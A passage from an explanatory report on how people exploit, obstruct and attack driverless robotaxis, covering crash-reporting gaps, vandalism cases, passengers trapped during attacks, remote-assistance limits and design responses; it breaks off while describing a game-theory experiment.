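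The researchers named the automated vehicle as the likely or possible main contributor in 23 of all 159 crashes (14%), about the same share as in front-to-rear crashes. In crashes with cyclists, it was three of five. Those five crashes don't fit the idea that reckless cyclists are usually to blame, but they are too few to show that automated vehicles usually are. The researchers also relied on accounts written by the companies.

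The records also don't show why the driver behind failed to stop. The driver may have been on the phone or following too closely, as people did behind automated cars in several studies of following distance. Reports listed the robotaxi as "stopped" before 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample, but that word covers both a car that has waited half a minute at a red light and one that has just halted in the middle of a clear road.

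### Harm that leaves no report

Several ways in which people's reactions to a robotaxi could hurt somebody fall outside the rules on reporting, the company's safety comparison, or both:

| What happens | Must the company report it? | Does it count in Waymo's injury figures? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver bumps a robotaxi from behind and has a sore neck, but nobody goes to hospital and the damage is under $1,000 | No | Only if Waymo reports it anyway |
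| A driver swerves round a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, without touching the robotaxi | Only if the robotaxi contributed, or somebody alleges that it did | No |
| A robotaxi brakes hard for a pedestrian and a passenger hits her head, but nothing collides | No | No |
| A pedestrian steps out and the robotaxi stops in time | No | No |

Waymo's safety page still says that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the current order no longer requires a report for an injury like the sore neck in the first row. Minor rear-end collisions are where the effects of hard braking would be expected to show up. Waymo may report crashes with such injuries anyway, but nobody outside the company can check how many it leaves out.

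The second row matters most for overtaking. In Rochester, drivers passed a slow shuttle at crosswalks, where it could hide a person who was crossing. If one of them had hit somebody, the shuttle would not have been part of the collision. The federal order covers such a crash only if the automated vehicle is alleged to have contributed by braking or steering, and the company learns of it. Waymo leaves these crashes out of its comparison with human drivers because police records don't count vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison fair, but it also leaves out this kind of harm.

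Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles, so if people do step in front of them expecting them to stop, the cars have nearly always done so. Drivers who rush across in front of them at junctions seem to fare similarly, since Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, against the 404 it would expect. But the totals would be the same if hardly anybody took such risks. Crash records can't show how often people do, because they leave out the times the car avoided a crash.

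The records would also miss the role of automated vehicles if a pedestrian learned from robotaxis to expect cars to stop, then stepped out in front of a human driver who did not. Police would record an ordinary collision, with no automated vehicle in the report. Thompson and colleagues found a small effect of this kind among the cyclists in their simulation.

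## Obstruction and vandalism of robotaxis

Crash records also leave out most cases in which somebody deliberately traps or damages a robotaxi, because these seldom involve a collision. Police, prosecutors and reporters have documented some of them, most often in San Francisco. Some people only blocked the cars, while others attacked them and did lasting damage. The difference matters in court because vandalism charges usually require damage.

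### Rocks, paint and traffic cones

The first episode to draw wide attention was in Arizona, where news outlets reported in 2018 that people were harassing the vans Waymo was testing on public roads. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall and colleagues, 2022) cites an NBC News report that people attacked automated vehicles with rocks. The paper gives no motive for the attacks and mentions no prosecution. Some Arizona residents may have turned against automated vehicles in general after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018.

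A crowd has also attacked a Waymo that an employee was driving manually, according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*. At about 10 pm on 9 July, just after an annual skateboarding event nearby had ended, the crowd surrounded the car in San Francisco's Mission District, jumped on its bonnet, roof and boot, and spray-painted it. The employee eventually steered the car out of the crowd, whereas a car driving itself would probably have stayed where it was.

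In July 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to stop Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on them. The group posted a video on X ahead of a vote on expanding robotaxi service in the city (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). It said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare". Many of the public comments to the state regulator that Nordhoff analysed made the same complaints. A cone does no damage, and Mollman mentions no arrests over the practice. But a robotaxi with a cone on it also blocks the street, so the protest delayed people stuck behind the car, just as the blockages the group complained about did.

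A man with a hatchet chased several Cruise cars, some carrying passengers, around San Francisco, according to *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025).

### A car burned in Chinatown

On the evening of 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo. Mollman describes a video in which people cheer as somebody starts breaking the windows with a skateboard. The crowd then set off fireworks inside the car, and it burned out. Firefighters received reports that about ten people took part. Nobody was hurt.

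The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) does not name the suspect but gives his age as 14. Officers searched his home on 27 March and seized evidence, and the District Attorney filed charges. Juvenile probation officers were to decide whether to arrest him or let him come to court from home. Courts usually keep juvenile cases confidential, so the outcome may not become public.

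Mollman could not tell whether the celebrations had got out of hand or the crowd had something against robotaxis. The fire came four months after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in the same city, and the cheering suggests that at least some people enjoyed seeing this particular car destroyed. But a 14-year-old with fireworks on a holiday evening could set fire to a car without having any opinion about automated driving. In the City of San Francisco's *Mayor London Breed on the Arson Incident of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2024), Breed called it an isolated incident.

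### Twenty cars in three days

Four months later, a company told San Francisco police that somebody had slashed the tyres of 20 of its automated vehicles between 24 and 26 June. Police linked all the slashings to one suspect in an overdue rental car, 36-year-old Ronaile Burton. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024) lists 17 times and places for the slashings, all within 31 hours.

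Police say that when a tow truck then came to collect the rental car, Burton slashed the tyres of both vehicles and broke their windows, then damaged five more vehicles along the waterfront with people inside. These attacks are the best evidence about motive. Burton had apparently sought out Waymos for two days, but by the end was attacking whatever was nearby.

Police first arrested Burton on 26 June, and Burton was released two days later without having to post bail, according to KQED. Police arrested Burton again on 3 July for the 17 earlier slashings. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) brought 17 counts of vandalism, each for more than $400 in damage. Burton pleaded not guilty, and the court ordered Burton held without bail. KQED reported that the public defender thought Burton needed help rather than jail.

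### Los Angeles, June 2025

Protests against federal immigration raids turned violent in downtown Los Angeles in early June 2025. People climbed on Waymos, smashed their windscreens and burned some of the cars completely. The company counted at least six damaged cars there and another in San Francisco, where there were also protests. Waymo told Mathews that passengers had got out before the attacks began and that nobody working for the company was hurt. It withdrew its cars from downtown on 9 June but kept operating in the rest of the city.

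Analysts estimate that each car costs $150,000 to $200,000, so replacing the six destroyed cars would cost around $1 million. Police told bystanders to keep away because burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

The police department told Mathews it did not know whether anyone had filed a report about the cars, and nobody seems to have reported a prosecution for the burned Waymos. Federal prosecutors did pursue other violence from the same protests. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California (2026) reported six guilty pleas so far over events at one freeway overpass on 8 June, where people threw rocks, fireworks and burning debris at highway patrol officers. Officers can testify about attacks on them, and those attacks carry heavier penalties, so it's unsurprising that prosecutors pursued these cases first.

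### Four attacks in six weeks

The most detailed charges concern Walker Reed Quinn, who was 45 when prosecutors charged him in August 2025 over four incidents in San Francisco's South of Market district. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) sets out the allegations:

- On 4 July he dived onto the bonnet of a Waymo and put a traffic cone on the car.
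- On 29 July he damaged the tyres and a mirror of one Waymo, and 26 minutes later damaged another nearby.
- On 11 August he shouted incoherently at a Waymo with a passenger inside, and stamped on its windscreen until it caved in.

Prosecutors also allege that he was on release in other felony cases at the time, including one involving damage to a Waymo. They asked the court to keep him in custody until trial. SFist (2025) describes him as well known in the neighbourhood, with a long criminal record. The charges are allegations, and no news outlet seems to have reported a verdict for either Quinn or Burton.

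### Fifty cars in a dead end, and eggs in Denver

People can disrupt a robotaxi service without touching a car. Riley Walz, a San Francisco "tech prankster", arranged for 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same moment. The cars backed up, and the company disabled rides until the next morning. Hong (2026) gives no date for the prank and mentions no legal action in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, published in August 2026. Hong calls the prank a denial-of-service attack, the computing term for swamping a service with more requests than it can handle, and uses it to argue for stricter cybersecurity rules. But stronger protection against hackers would not have stopped the participants, who ordered rides as any customer would and did not break into anything.

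The prank relied on the company sending a car to anyone who asks, not on the cars' caution, which Millard-Ball expected people to exploit. Fifty taxi drivers heading for the same dead end would probably have noticed the queue and turned round or phoned someone.

Attacks on robotaxis continued in 2026. On 11 July, Los Angeles police arrested a man whom a bystander had filmed attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, and he faced possible vandalism charges, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (MyNewsLA, 2026). That month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported an attack in San Francisco on a car with a passenger aboard.

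The longest-running case of the year is in Denver, where a man has been trapping and egging Waymos since September. The police have pictures of him and know he drives a silver Toyota Corolla, but as of early December they had not publicly named him. The car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers.

Waymo counts at least 30 eggings, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) gives seven as the number in October alone, perhaps because the police report dates from that month. Prosecutors declined to file criminal charges and called it a civil matter, but the District Attorney's spokesman said his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the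 City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the man.

### What people have against the cars

Only the cone protesters publicly explained their motives. Police, reporters or bystanders inferred everyone else's, and some of those inferences are much better supported than others.

Safety and traffic are the best-documented complaints about robotaxis. Safe Street Rebel raised both, and new incidents keep adding to them. In 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a Mission District corner shop, and The Frisc reports that his death became a rallying point for opponents. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state about Waymos that had worsened the traffic jams on 4 July 2026. But nobody accused of damaging a car appears to have given safety or traffic as the reason. People who object to how the cars drive mostly seem to write to officials or put a traffic cone on a car's bonnet.

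Fear for drivers' jobs may explain the eggings in Denver. They began when Waymo's service did, and somebody who drives a car leased out for Lyft work probably competes with Waymo for passengers. But the registration shows only who owns the car, and the man has made no public statement. The grievance has official backing in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani has refused to renew Waymo's licence and cites the city's taxi drivers.

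O'Kane (2025), in *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*, attributes the burning and damaging of several cars to public resistance to technology companies, especially those that enable surveillance, as the federal government stepped up deportations. Robotaxis film the streets they drive through, so concern about surveillance has some basis. Waymo says it refuses government requests for footage that are too broad or unlawful, which implies that it may comply with others. In both the Burton and Denver cases, police got their pictures of the suspect from the cars' cameras.

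But O'Kane quotes no one who burned a car, and the Los Angeles fires have a simpler explanation, which is that the Waymos were easy targets. An empty car stopped in a crowd has no driver to object or drive it away, and people may feel that only a rich company loses by the damage. People there also wrecked Lime's electric scooters and vandalised dumpsters, and Mathews reports that it was unclear whether they had singled out the Waymos. Knowing how many ordinary cars on the same streets survived would help separate anger at Waymo from convenience. If cars parked beside the burning Waymos were untouched, the crowd was choosing its targets. Both explanations could be true of different people in the same crowd, since the first person to smash a windscreen may have had a reason that those who joined in later didn't share.

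Walz's prank was for amusement, and the Chinatown fire may have been too, though destroying a car is much more serious than ordering 50 of them. Burton and Quinn fit none of these motives well. One allegedly went on to attack a tow truck and cars with people in them, and the other was shouting incoherently. Resentment may partly explain why they chose robotaxis, but the accounts suggest they had troubles that Waymo did not cause and could not fix by driving better.

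### Incidents and offenders

No operator, police force or insurer seems to publish a count of attacks on robotaxis, let alone a rate per mile or per ride. News reports therefore show how varied the incidents are but not how common. Counts from the main episodes also show why a simple total would mislead:

| Episode | Robotaxis affected | People thought responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Chinatown fire, February 2024 | 1 | About 10 |
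| San Francisco tyre slashings, June 2024 | 20 | 1 |
| Los Angeles protests, June 2025 | At least 6 | Unknown |
| South of Market, July and August 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| Walz's prank | 50 | 50, plus any organisers |
| Denver eggings, from September 2026 | At least 30 | 1 |

If the allegations are right, three people account for 54 of these incidents. A city's monthly count could therefore fall sharply after police arrest one person, even if nobody else's opinion of robotaxis has changed. The Chinatown fire would count as one incident, although it involved about ten people and a cheering crowd.

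Police figures alone would miss many incidents. Waymo's investigator reported seven of the roughly 30 Denver eggings to the police, though some of the others may have happened after that report. Waymo could provide much more complete figures, since its cars record what happens around them, but it doesn't publish a log of these incidents. California collects some incident reports from the company, which The Frisc describes as haphazard because the rules exempt most incidents in which the software was driving. The state was due to change those rules in 2026, but they concern traffic incidents and may well still not cover a slashed tyre.

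Some attacks do appear in crash data, but they look like accidents. Waymo accuses a Tesla owner, Konstantine Nikka-Sher Piterman, of deliberately ramming one of its cars from behind and then threatening the employee who came to deal with it. In a table of crashes, that would look like a driver failing to stop in time.

An attack rate for robotaxis would also need to be compared with the rate for ordinary vehicles. People slash the tyres of ordinary cars and rob taxi drivers, and nobody has established whether a robotaxi is more likely to be attacked than a taxi on the same streets.

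### Vandalism law and lost time

California prosecutors can bring a more serious vandalism charge when the damage reaches $400. Waymo claimed about $22,000 from Burton for damage to 19 cars, or nearly $1,200 a car, well above that threshold. Someone with earlier vandalism convictions can still face a serious charge for less damage, as Quinn did on one count.

Egging is harder to prosecute. According to Tangermann, the Denver eggings cost Waymo roughly $2,000, or about $67 for each of the 30 cars. Denver's prosecutors, who are applying Colorado law, objected that they saw no damage. They may still find some, since egg can harm paint.

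Waymo can also take vandals to court. In July 2024 it sued Burton and Piterman, the first time it had sued over damaged cars, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. The Independent puts the total claim at around $271,000, about three-quarters of it punitive damages. A company has little hope of collecting that much from someone who relies on a public defender. Waymo may want publicity more than the money, as a warning to people who have something to lose. It can't sue the man in Denver until he is identified.

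Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in October 2025, after another attack in Los Angeles that weekend, that the company was working with police to pursue people who damage its cars. "We're not standing for it," she said. She also mentioned a friendlier approach, putting local artists' designs on some of the cars. In a milder comment on Denver, a company spokesman called vandalism unacceptable and said Waymo supports officers who decide that what they see warrants enforcement.

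Arrest did not always stop the attacks. Quinn allegedly attacked all four cars while on release, and at least one of the earlier cases against him also involved a Waymo. Burton's second arrest was for slashings committed before his first arrest, so we can't tell from his case whether release led to more slashings.

Vandalism law protects property, and the Denver man has mostly just delayed Waymo's cars. If he had boxed in a taxi with a driver and thrown things at him, the driver could have reported it to police as a frightened witness, and there might have been an offence against a person, whereas the evidence from an empty Waymo is limited to video and dirt on the car.

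## Passengers held inside robotaxis during attacks

The man in Denver traps empty Waymos, but blocking an occupied robotaxi also traps its passengers. Several passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles have been stuck in a stopped car while strangers harassed, threatened or attacked them, and two of them described attacks in 2026 in some detail.

### Six minutes in January, ten in May

In January 2026 Doug Fulop, a 37-year-old who works in the technology industry, was riding home from a night out in San Francisco with two other people. The New York Times interviewed him for an article reprinted as The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), and SFist retold it with further details. Events ran in this order:

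1. A man crossed the street in front of the Waymo, doubled back and began screaming at Fulop.
2. He punched the windows and tried to lift the car, which did not move. He yelled that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot.
3. They called Waymo's support staff, who told them to stay inside. Nobody at the company took control of the car.
4. A crowd gathered, and some of the onlookers seemed to be cheering the man on.
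5. Something distracted him. Once he had moved far enough away, the car drove off by itself.
6. The police arrived later and confirmed Fulop's account.

The attack lasted about six minutes. Neither article reports how soon the support staff answered or how long the man stood in front of the car. He was also at the windows, so he can't have stood there the whole time.

Sherman Watson told the San Francisco Chronicle that two men attacked his Waymo for about ten minutes late on the night of 9 May, while he was in the front passenger seat. They stopped the car at a traffic light at Pierce and Lombard streets, in the Marina District, and one of them grabbed its bumper. They smashed windows, shattered the windscreen and climbed on the car. Watson asked the remote staff to move it, but they declined, and he tried to sound the horn but couldn't. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought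 therapy afterwards, and said he had feared the men would kill him. Barmann and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), an entry in a public register of harm involving AI, both summarise his account.

The police confirmed what happened in January, but Watson is the only source for the account of the May attack. Footage from the car could show whether his account is accurate, but Waymo has refused to give it to him. According to Barmann, the police can't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wants to press charges. They recorded the attack as "malicious mischief", a category for property damage, which in effect makes Waymo the victim.

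Other cases have been less violent. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reports that in 2024 two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo carrying a woman and asked for her phone number while the car waited. Gazetteer SF describes a video in which a man tries the door handle of a Waymo at a traffic light, pulls out a knife, waves it around and walks away. In another video, men jump on and off a stopped Waymo whose passengers have already got out.

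### Why the car stays where it is

A robotaxi keeps the same safety margin around attackers as around pedestrians, so it waits when a man stands in front of it. It also waits when a man is punching a side window, because he is so close that pulling away would take the rear wheels past his feet. In January, the car drove off without being told to as soon as the man had stepped back, which is consistent with this rule.

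Remote assistance doesn't get round the rule, because the staff advise and the software decides. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission on 28 January, includes the company's plan for passenger safety. Together with what the company has told the Senate, it shows how little anyone can do to move a blocked car:

| Who | What they can do during an attack |
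|---|---|
| Passenger | Lock the doors, call support or 911, and sound the horn if the screen or app offers it |
| Rider Support | Talk to the passengers and call 911 |
| Remote Assistance | Watch the cameras, suggest a way out, and play warnings through the outside speakers |
| Event Response Team (US staff only) | All of this, and in rare cases move a stopped car a short distance |
| Police officer at the scene | Drive the car by hand, once the Event Response Team allows it |

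The team's power to move a car, listed in the fourth row, is unlikely to get passengers away from an attack, because it is meant for jobs such as clearing a freeway lane. The car would move at 2 miles an hour (3 km/h), slower than a walk, and by February 2026 the team had never used this power outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The team is based in the United States, and only about half of the roughly 70 remote staff on duty at any time are there, so it can't have more than about 35 people on duty for the whole fleet.

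The warnings include a recorded message telling people to stop because the authorities are on their way. The message might deter a teenager, but it is unlikely to stop someone who is already smashing a windscreen.

### What a taxi driver could do

A taxi driver in Fulop's position could have pulled away while the man was at the windows. On Watson's empty road, a driver could have reversed or gone through the red light. Drivers can also sound the horn, or edge forward until the person in the way steps aside. To decide, they guess whether the person is drunk, bluffing or armed, and they sometimes guess wrong. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, told Axios (*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026) that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation". He thinks machine learning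 is at its worst in those situations.

A human driver attacked along with a passenger has a strong reason to drive away, whereas remote staff are in no danger themselves and answer to a company that will have to explain any injury.

But a driver isn't always an advantage. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. He told The New York Times that he felt safer than he would have with a driver, who might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone. The car's cameras were also recording. His attackers seem to have wanted his belongings, and locked doors are a good defence against people who can be put off by a few minutes' delay, though not against somebody who wants to hurt the passengers or wreck the car.

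### Whether the car should move

One argument for a robotaxi staying still during an attack is that it is heavy enough to kill someone. If Watson's Waymo had driven at the man holding its bumper, it could have killed him, whereas Watson came away with a possible cut. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian, which shows the danger of moving when somebody is close to the car. In January there was also a crowd, and most of the people in it had not touched the car.

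Mistakes would also add up across a fleet. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone attacks an occupied robotaxi once in a million rides. Suppose also that software trained to spot attackers mistakes a harmless person, such as a friend banging on the window or a stranger pointing out a flat tyre, for an attacker once in 100,000 rides. At half a million rides a week, there would be one real attack and ten false alarms every fortnight. If the cars pushed forward every time, they would push at somebody harmless ten times out of eleven.

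Fulop argues that the company took away passengers' ordinary means of escape and put nothing in its place. "As passengers, we deserve more safety than that", he told The New York Times. Nobody was badly hurt in either attack, but the passengers could not know that at the time, and Watson had to sit in the car while the glass broke in front of him. The Waymo that a crowd burned in Chinatown in 2024 was empty when they threw fireworks into it, but nothing about the car would have stopped them if it had been full. Passengers can open the doors and leave, as those in the Gazetteer video did, but that puts them on the street with the people they are trying to avoid.

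Staying still also becomes less safe once people know the car will do it. A robber who is sure the car won't move needs only one accomplice to stand in front of it. Millard-Ball's argument about crosswalks applies here too, but with much more at stake than a few seconds.

Both sides are partly right, but they are mostly arguing about different moments in an attack. Driving at a man who is holding the bumper is very hard to defend, but driving off is much easier to defend when the attacker is at the side window and the road ahead is clear. Fulop's car may have had a chance to do that before it finally left.

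### Letting the car push its way out

The smallest change would be to shrink the safety margin at the sides when passengers report an attack, so that the car could drive away past somebody standing next to it. It could also reverse if nobody was behind it. This might have shortened the January attack. In May, reversing might have worked if the man was holding the front bumper, but one man at each end would have blocked the car.

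Creeping forward into somebody is riskier. Most people step back from a car moving towards them, and human drivers rely on this at crowded crossings. But someone who is drunk or enraged may not step back, and someone who has climbed onto the bonnet can fall under the wheels. A car moving at walking pace also can't outrun an attacker, who could get angrier and follow it.

If a car acted solely on a passenger's report of an attack, an impatient passenger could make a false report to get past a slow pedestrian. Having remote staff check the cameras first would prevent most such misuse and most of the false alarms in the example, but it would add some delay.

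### Driving from a distance

Remote staff could drive the car themselves instead of advising its software. Tesla allows its staff to do this at up to 10 miles an hour (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Remote driving is therefore possible, and the companies that rule it out do so by choice.

Delay is one of the dangers of driving the car remotely. Waymo (2026) puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. An agent in America would act on a picture 0.15 seconds old, and the command would take another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. If the agent needs a second to react, the car travels 1.2 metres at 2 miles an hour before it responds to someone stepping in front of it, and 5.8 metres, more than its own length, at 10 miles an hour. Markey's office cites research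 suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no federal standard for such delays.

If the car could brake for itself during remote driving, that would solve the delay problem, but an attacker could still stop the car by standing in front of it. Remote driving frees the passengers only if the agent can override the software, and then the agent, watching a screen, is the only protection for people outside.

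Remote staff also make mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A link that lets staff drive a car might also let a hacker drive it. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) lists avoiding this risk as a benefit of the design of Aurora's driverless trucks, which nobody can steer, brake or accelerate remotely. The shuttle company May Mobility told Markey that its staff have no access to those controls either.

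### A control for the passenger

A passenger override would let the person most at risk decide when to leave, either by pressing a button that makes the car drive away or by moving to the driver's seat and taking the wheel. But some people take robotaxis because they have been drinking or can't drive, so they couldn't safely take the wheel. A frightened passenger is also a poor judge of whether anyone is standing behind the car. Thieves could also take the car by getting in or by forcing a passenger to press the button.

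Milder controls carry less risk. In its January filing, Waymo listed two new features, a horn that passengers can sound and an on-screen prompt for urgent help. Watson couldn't honk a horn in May, more than three months later. The wording of the filing may explain why. Riders "may be prompted" to use these features, which suggests that the car or the staff decide when to offer them. Keeping the horn on the screen at all times would be a simple improvement, though the noise would disturb people living nearby. It would probably have helped Watson, who was on a dark street, more than Fulop, whose attacker was already being watched.

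Answering passengers' calls faster would also help. Waymo says its support staff typically answer within 60 seconds, which is reasonable for a lost phone but is a sixth of the length of an attack like the one in January.

### Calling the police

Waymo's staff already call 911 without being asked. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The agent could move the car because nobody was standing in its way.

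Police can also do things remote staff can't, such as driving a stuck car away, as an officer had to do with a Waymo during the response to a shooting in Austin in March 2026. But officers have to get there first, and in January they arrived after the car had gone. A direct line to the police, with live video, could save the minute or two it takes to explain where the car is and what is happening, but it couldn't shorten the officers' drive.

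Closer links reduce privacy, because the cameras film the passengers too. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that the company disabled a car and alerted the police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Toy guns can look real, so the call is easy to defend. Still, Waymo went to the police itself about riders it suspected, but wouldn't give Watson the video of the attack on him. A rule that passengers can have footage of an attack on themselves would cost the company little, and would reduce privacy only for the attackers and anyone else in view.

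### What regulators have asked for

Most of the official questions in 2026 have been about remote staff in general. Senator Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February, and all of them refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the findings on 31 March, and he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate. He also announced a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, the delay in their connection to the car and what companies must report. None of these standards would settle whether a car may move while somebody is attacking it. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues for judging whether the car and its remote helpers are acceptably safe together. By that test, it would matter a good deal that neither could get Watson away.

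In a July letter to the state about the 4 July traffic jams, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie called for companies to prove, before they deploy, that their cars can respond in real time when something goes wrong. Such a test could sensibly include an attack.

California's Public Utilities Commission has the most direct power over this issue, because a robotaxi company must send it a new passenger safety plan whenever a change in operations materially affects the old one. Anyone may protest the plan within 20 days. The section on assaults and harassment in Waymo's January plan deals with riders who misbehave. The plan puts attackers outside the car under "unsafe scenarios", alongside road closures and natural disasters, and Waymo's first response to all of these is to send its cars elsewhere. This protects later passengers but doesn't help one whose car is already surrounded. In July Barmann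 wrote that the company hadn't done much to address the problem.

Liability gives companies a reason to leave the rule as it is. A taxi driver who hits an attacker while escaping can say that he had two seconds to decide and feared for his life, but a company would have to defend a decision its engineers made months earlier for every car in the fleet. However, a passenger hurt in a stationary car could argue that the company knew people were trapping its cars and left its customers inside. In either case, the best evidence would be the video, which the company would hold.

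## Making driverless cars harder to exploit

Most people who push ahead of a robotaxi want to save a few seconds and mean no harm to anyone inside, so companies and cities can discourage them more gently than they would an attacker. Waymo, for example, has already made its cars less likely to wait.

### Firmer driving

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. The change also affects people who take advantage of the cars' passivity. Katherine Bindley, who wrote the article, explained in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together,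 the Waymo always used to let the other car go first. Now a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to take its turn.

At a stop sign, a car can be firm without endangering anyone. Two seconds after pulling away at a normal rate, it is doing about 14 km/h and can stop comfortably in under 3 metres, so it can show that it means to go and still give way if the other driver goes too. A driver who wrongly expects it to wait loses a second or two. A pedestrian has much more to lose, and firmness deters her only if she thinks the car might hit her. (Sequential Chicken, the model in which a car occasionally refuses to yield, has the same drawback.)

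Residents have noticed a change in how Waymos drive. Marc Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal that he was walking over a crosswalk when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. This surprised him, and he guessed that the company had made the software more aggressive. A company might want habitual jaywalkers to think so, but Schreiber was using a crosswalk. Passengers benefit from the change. Jennifer Jeffries used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck, but she now rides in them there, though she sometimes finds that they pass other cars very closely.

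Some of the new behaviour breaks traffic rules. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and Bindley's article describes another changing lanes without signalling. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents, but said the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Waymo told Bindley that it had not set out to make its cars bend the rules. The Verge Today connects the more assertive driving with Waymo's failures to stop for school buses in Austin, where the school district reported at least four more after a software update meant to fix the problem. The connection is plausible but unproven, since a car can also pass a school bus because it or a remote agent has misread the situation.

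Cyclists' reactions are mixed, and the evidence is thin. One reader told Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) that a Waymo would have hit him on his way to Golden Gate Park if he had been less alert. Another had watched a Waymo stop for a floating plastic bag and hold up traffic for a whole light cycle, so the cars can still be timid. Waymo says it designs its cars to leave at least three feet (0.9 metres) when passing a cyclist, and that staff of the League of American Bicyclists were impressed, though they were judging the cars as passengers. According to road.cc, Christopher White of the San Francisco Bike Coalition says Waymo has told campaigners that pulling into bike lanes for pick-ups and drop-offs is "normal practice". Streetsblog NYC (2026) also complains about cars pulling into bike lanes.

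Even before the change, the cars did not give way to everyone. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes Geoffrey Fowler's 2024 test, in which he put a foot into the crosswalk more than 20 times and the Waymos stopped about three times in ten. Waymo said its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward motion, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't. Fowler found he could make one stop by darting out.

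A car that yields mainly to people who look determined favours pushy people over those who are polite, can't move quickly, or wait for a car to stop before they trust it. Philip Koopman argued that driverless cars should conspicuously stop for anyone standing on a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to do the same. This would not make the cars easier to exploit, because pedestrians already have priority there. Refusing to yield is much easier to defend where the car has priority.

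Stepping out in front of a driverless car still carries some risk. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing away from a junction in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Children are also the least likely to know how assertively a company has programmed its cars to drive.

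Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison showing whether people now cut in front of Waymos less often. Waymo could make one from its own recordings.

### Punishing repeat offenders

Firmer driving affects everyone who meets the car, including people who have never exploited a driverless car. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to penalise only those who had. The idea comes from the "folk theorem" of game theory, which holds that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each can later punish the other for cheating.

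In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks the best reply to it. Here the car leads and the human driver follows. Normally the leader chooses whatever earns it the most, given that reply. A Stackelberg punishment adds a ceiling on what the follower can earn:

maximise V_car(s, r(s)), subject to V_driver(s, r(s)) ≤ θ

Here s is the car's strategy, r(s) is the driver's best reply to it, V is the expected payoff to each, and θ is the ceiling on the driver's payoff. The car therefore holds the driver's expected payoff down to θ in the way that reduces its own the least. Without such a limit, the harshest punishment might be to block the road indefinitely or to cause a crash.

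The researchers, at Brown University, tested this in an online game with 55 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It worked like this:

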